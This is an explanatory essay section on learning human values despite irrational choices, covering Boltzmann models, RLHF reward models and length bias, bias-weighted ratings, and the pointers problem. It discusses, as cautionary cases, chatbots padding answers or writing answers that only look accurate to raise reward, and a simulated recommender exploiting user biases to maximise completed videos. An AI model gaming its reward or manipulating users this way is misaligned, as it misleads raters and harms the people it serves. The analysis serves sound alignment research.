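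Designers can also protect against unknown errors by treating people's choices as less reliable. For two options, the Boltzmann model gives the probability that someone chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r is the person's reward and β measures how reliably they choose what they value more. If β is 0, they choose at random. Suppose a buyer picks an offer worth one unit less to them than the alternative. Under the model, the probability of this is 27 per cent if β is 1, but only 0.7 per cent if β is 5. An observer who assumes that β is 5 will think a mistake so unlikely that they change their estimate of the buyer's values instead.

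Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating a person's rationality (β) does more harm than underestimating it. They estimated β by giving people goals to pursue, then used the estimate to interpret the same people's choices when their goals were unknown. This improved the inferences even when people's errors were systematic. A designer who isn't sure which influences to exclude can take the simple precaution of estimating β this way, although a low β makes the system learn more slowly from good choices too.

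Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose an observer assumes that people turn rewards into behaviour by a process *f*, but they really use a process *g*. The main condition for the observer's model to be robust to this error is that

if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

R₂ is the person's true reward function, R₁ is the one the observer infers, and *d* is the distance between them. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate found that very small errors in the model can produce very large distances.

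The two-offer buyer shows how this can happen. Suppose the buyer slightly prefers £3 and would choose it 50.1 per cent of the time, but a small influence that the observer leaves out reduces this to 49.9 per cent. The observer infers that £1 is better. The distance ignores the overall size of rewards, so it takes its maximum value of 1. Such an error could be harmful, because near-even choices don't always mean that the buyer hardly cares. The Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward, so the same choices could come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses very erratically.

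These results are compatible with *Human irrationality*, because a rough model can help in most simulated cases and still offer no guarantee for a particular person. A designer can probably accept that in a machine that recommends chocolate, but perhaps not in one that makes medical decisions.

### Reward models and long answers

Developers of chatbots now face the same choice when they train on human judgements. A rater reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. Developers usually train the reward model with the Boltzmann formula, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers.

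When extended to longer menus, that formula makes its own assumption about relevance, namely that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a textbook on machine learning from human preferences, points out that this assumption treats context-dependent preferences as irrational. Under it, Sen's guest, who takes an apple only if another is left in the basket, would count as inconsistent.

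Designers may also want the score to ignore length, order or formatting, because raters can favour a long or neatly formatted answer that is no more helpful. If *q* is the question, *c* is the content of an answer and *s* is its style, the condition is

r(*q*, *c*, *s*) = r(*q*, *c*, *s*′)

for any two styles *s* and *s*′. This is the relevance assumption with style in place of the wheel.

Designers can easily exclude the order in which a rater saw the answers, because a reward model usually scores one answer at a time and never receives its position. They can't withhold an answer's length, because the text reveals it. Instead, they can pad some answers without adding anything useful and train the model to treat each padded answer and its original as a tie.

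Suppose that raters choose the longer of two answers 73 per cent of the time when it has 200 extra words, and that the reward model can detect no other difference between them. Trained only on these choices, the model will predict that the longer answer is chosen 73 per cent of the time. If the designers add an equal number of tied pairs with the same difference in length, the best prediction falls to 61.5 per cent, the average of 73 and 50. With nine tied pairs for every real one, it falls to 52.3 per cent, which is still slightly above the 50 per cent that would mean no preference for length.

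The result is better if the model can detect what the longer answers contain. Perhaps raters preferred them because they covered more of the question. Padding doesn't add coverage, so the model can fit both sets of data by rewarding coverage and ignoring length. But if the designers made the short versions by cutting examples, the tied pairs would teach the model that examples are worthless. The designers decide what counts as "only a difference in length" when they write those pairs.

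The designers choose which attributes to exclude without checking what each rater weighed. One rater may pick a long answer because its length makes it seem authoritative, without ever considering the length. Another may want the details and weigh length on purpose. Armstrong's assumption excludes length from only the first rater's values, while the designers' rule excludes it from both, just as an economist would call the wheel a frame for every buyer.

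If the second rater did want a longer answer, the reward model doesn't capture that preference. It might give the same score to a brief reply and a full explanation if the designers had classed the difference as style. It could also fail to mark down a 300-word summary when the person asked for 50 words, even though the length was part of the request.

The designers still have a good reason to be strict. In the example, each extra word raises the score by only about 0.005, but a chatbot trained to maximise the score could gain 5 points by adding 1,000 words of padding. The reward model would then predict that over 99 per cent of raters prefer the padded answer. Raters who like an extra paragraph have not asked for 1,000 words of padding, so ignoring length may serve them better than extrapolating from a mild preference. It would be better still to find out what they liked about the extra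 paragraph.

Raters may also disagree about length, and a model that treats them as one noisy person can misrepresent the group. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a different loss function for such mixed populations. In a test on simulated users calibrated to real ones, this loss function reduced disagreement with the population's overall preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. That helps a designer represent the group more accurately, but it doesn't establish which of the raters' reasons should count.

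### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

A method from 2026 judges individual choices instead of excluding an attribute altogether. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability *D* that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then give that comparison its own value of β:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

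Here θ is the probability of bias at which β falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. If *k* is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a 10 per cent probability of bias gets a β of about 0.98, and one with a 90 per cent probability gets about 0.02. When β is that low, the formula predicts nearly even odds whatever the scores are, so the choice has little effect on the scores.

*D* depends on which answer the rater chose. The Linda problem describes an outspoken former philosophy student and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. A rater who avoids this mistake should keep nearly full weight. Discarding every comparison in which people tend to go wrong would also discard the correct answers.

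Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions designed to produce biased answers. One has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring and sunk costs, and the other has 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. For each question, they paired an unbiased answer with a biased one. They simulated poor raters instead of using human ones, marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of four pairs.

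With the illustrative values above and a judge that is always right, the three biased labels together would at first affect the scores only about one-eighteenth as much as the unbiased one. The researchers report that models trained this way chose unbiased answers significantly more often than models trained without the adjustment, and that performance on unrelated tasks did not suffer.

The experiment shows that a system can recover the intended answers from mostly biased labels if it has a separate source of information about bias. It doesn't show that the source is right about people's values. In the Linda problem, the correct answer follows from logic. But a method that treats every sunk-cost choice as an error would give less weight to the concertgoer's choice to go out in the snow, even if she sincerely hates waste. The judge would also need to know what she cares about.

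### Values in a person's own concepts

The difference between length and detail shows why a designer's description of an excluded factor matters. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that people's values depend on things in their own model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, in statistical terms, because we infer them from what we see and hear rather than observing them directly.

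People also care about how things are, not just how they seem. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but few of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world highly. From many such rankings, the AI might learn that people mostly want mass graves kept out of the news. Similarly, a chatbot trained on raters' impressions could learn to write answers that look accurate, whether or not they are.

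To apply the relevance assumption, a machine has to express the excluded factor in the person's terms. A camera records the number on the wheel and the hazelnuts as different patterns of coloured dots, but the buyer's modeller lists "nuts", not dots. If the machine excluded every pattern absent from the list, it would exclude the nuts as well. It first has to find out which patterns the buyer means by "nuts", and it may have no such concept of its own.

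Wentworth's view also explains the sales tax case better. A shopper cares about how much money they actually have left, so the tax matters to them even when they don't think about it. On this view, an observer should ask which concepts the person values, then use the facts to work out what affects those concepts. But the shopper's list contains only the shelf price, so the observer must still identify the concept behind it.

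Some concepts don't refer to anything real. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, and a machine that uses their model of the world will plan for ghosts. If the machine uses a better model with no ghosts in it, part of the person's values no longer has a definite meaning. A commenter on Wentworth's post thought that designers should not impose a solution. People often discover that something they valued was not what they thought, and the commenter thought the machine should learn how they would want to handle such discoveries.

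Raters' beliefs about the machine can also lead to errors. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a rater who prefers a short path near a cliff because they assume the agent can follow it safely. If training on that preference produces an agent that falls, the rater should have chosen the longer path. They weighed the agent's skill as evidence but misjudged it. A system that attributed the choice to a fondness for cliffs would confuse a belief with a value, and the relevance assumption wouldn't rule this out.

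*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions a premise that all these methods share, that a reward function can represent what people value. It argues that people construct some of their preferences, and that some of their values may not be comparable on a single scale. If a rater decides what matters only while comparing two answers, the machine can only record what the rater decided then, and a different pair of answers might have led to a different decision.

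### Learning the categories from labelled examples

Nobody could write down every concept people use and every influence they dismiss. In the first of his two posts called *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong considers whether a machine could learn the categories "preference", "belief" and "bias" from a few labelled examples. The labels might mark anchoring in a particular scenario as a bias, and people as at least weakly rational.

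In his optimistic case, these labels let the machine learn from the vast amount people have written about their own minds in psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without the labels, the machine can treat this writing only as more human behaviour. A politician's speech, for example, may just be an attempt to win votes, so the machine has no basis for treating its content as true. Once the labels give the machine a rough model of what a preference is, it can start to use the writing as evidence and learn to recognise lies, metaphors and exaggerations.

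In the pessimistic case, the labels don't identify a natural boundary between preferences and biases. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very similar to a taste in chocolate, and quite different from other biases such as hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one knew what would happen. The brain also reuses its parts, so that some moral judgements about purity, for instance, draw on the emotion of disgust. The machine may therefore learn categories that match the labelled examples but are wrong for other cases. Adding labels corrects the cases most like the new examples, but errors reappear in less similar ones. A more intelligent machine would have the same problem, because its instructions would still be ambiguous.

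People seem to infer one another's preferences easily, so the machine might copy how they do it. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" and suggests extracting the assumptions people already make about one another. A commenter objected that the method people use to infer preferences is just as impossible to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves. Armstrong accepts this in his pessimistic case, where the machine would need some understanding of human judgement before it could find the part of the brain that judges.

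Work by Horter and colleagues gives the optimistic case some support. Their judges were general-purpose language models that already had some ability to recognise biases, presumably because they had learned from human writing. But for some kinds of bias, one judge identified the less biased answer as the more biased one. The researchers corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each kind. A few labels therefore helped a lot, but they were also needed to establish which answer was more biased. The test used biases that psychologists had already named, while Armstrong's pessimistic case is mainly about biases they haven't named.

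Another commenter, Sammy Martin, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. The same beliefs and preferences should affect both, while many biases should affect them differently. Suppose a buyer offers £3 after the wheel stops at £100, but later approves of a friend who offered £1 in the same situation. The difference suggests that something distorted at least one of the judgements. A machine could search large amounts of data for such differences and ask for labels only where it finds them. Martin accepted that some labels would still be necessary. The method would also miss any bias that affected both judgements equally.

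Labels can also come from people who don't realise they are supplying them. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* warns that programmers who correct an "error" in a value-learning system are often putting their own preferences into it. For example, a programmer who sees the system rewarding longer answers and fixes it is judging what raters want. If the programmer records the fix as a label, with a reason, others can at least dispute it.

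### Exploiting the errors a machine has learned

A machine that knows which influences bypass a person's judgement also knows how to change their choices without their noticing. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system that chooses one video a day from 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

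e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and Δ_p how far it is from the tricks that work on them. The user's benefit, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100Δ_R². Tricks therefore make people watch but do them no good.

Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.07 and Δ_p² = 0.70. The user would gain 3 points from it but has a 46 per cent chance of finishing. Another has Δ_R² = 0.12 and Δ_p² = 0.14, so the user would lose 2 points but has a 77 per cent chance of finishing. A system rewarded for completed videos will choose the second.

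The simulation gave similar results on average. A system that had full information about the user and was designed to maximise completed videos got the user to finish a video about 77 per cent of the time, but left the user about 2.4 points worse off. A system that always picked the video the user would like best got a completed video only 46 per cent of the time, but left the user about 3 points better off. Among the systems designed to maximise completed videos, the one that started with information only about the user's preferences did the least harm, though it became more harmful as it learned which tricks worked.

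Gorman and Armstrong's main result follows from their assumption that tricks increase watching and add no benefit. But that assumption is realistic for many tricks, and the simulation shows that a system that understands people better doesn't help them if it has the wrong goal. They conclude that a machine should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then working out values from behaviour.

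That advice is hard to follow, because an observer can't learn values without some assumption about error. But the three ways of leaving out the wheel differ in how much they reveal. An error model has to estimate how far each number moves the buyer's offer, which a dishonest seller would want to know. Padding answers and training on ties requires only the judgement that padding doesn't matter. A designer who can choose between them therefore has a reason to prefer the method that measures less.

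This protection is limited, because a capable system can learn about anchoring from any psychology textbook. The machine's goal matters more. If it tries to maximise a reward function that satisfies the relevance assumption, it gains nothing directly by changing the wheel. But a machine that earns a commission on whatever the buyer pays would earn more by making the wheel stop at £100, and it could use a good model of the buyer's biases to estimate how much more.
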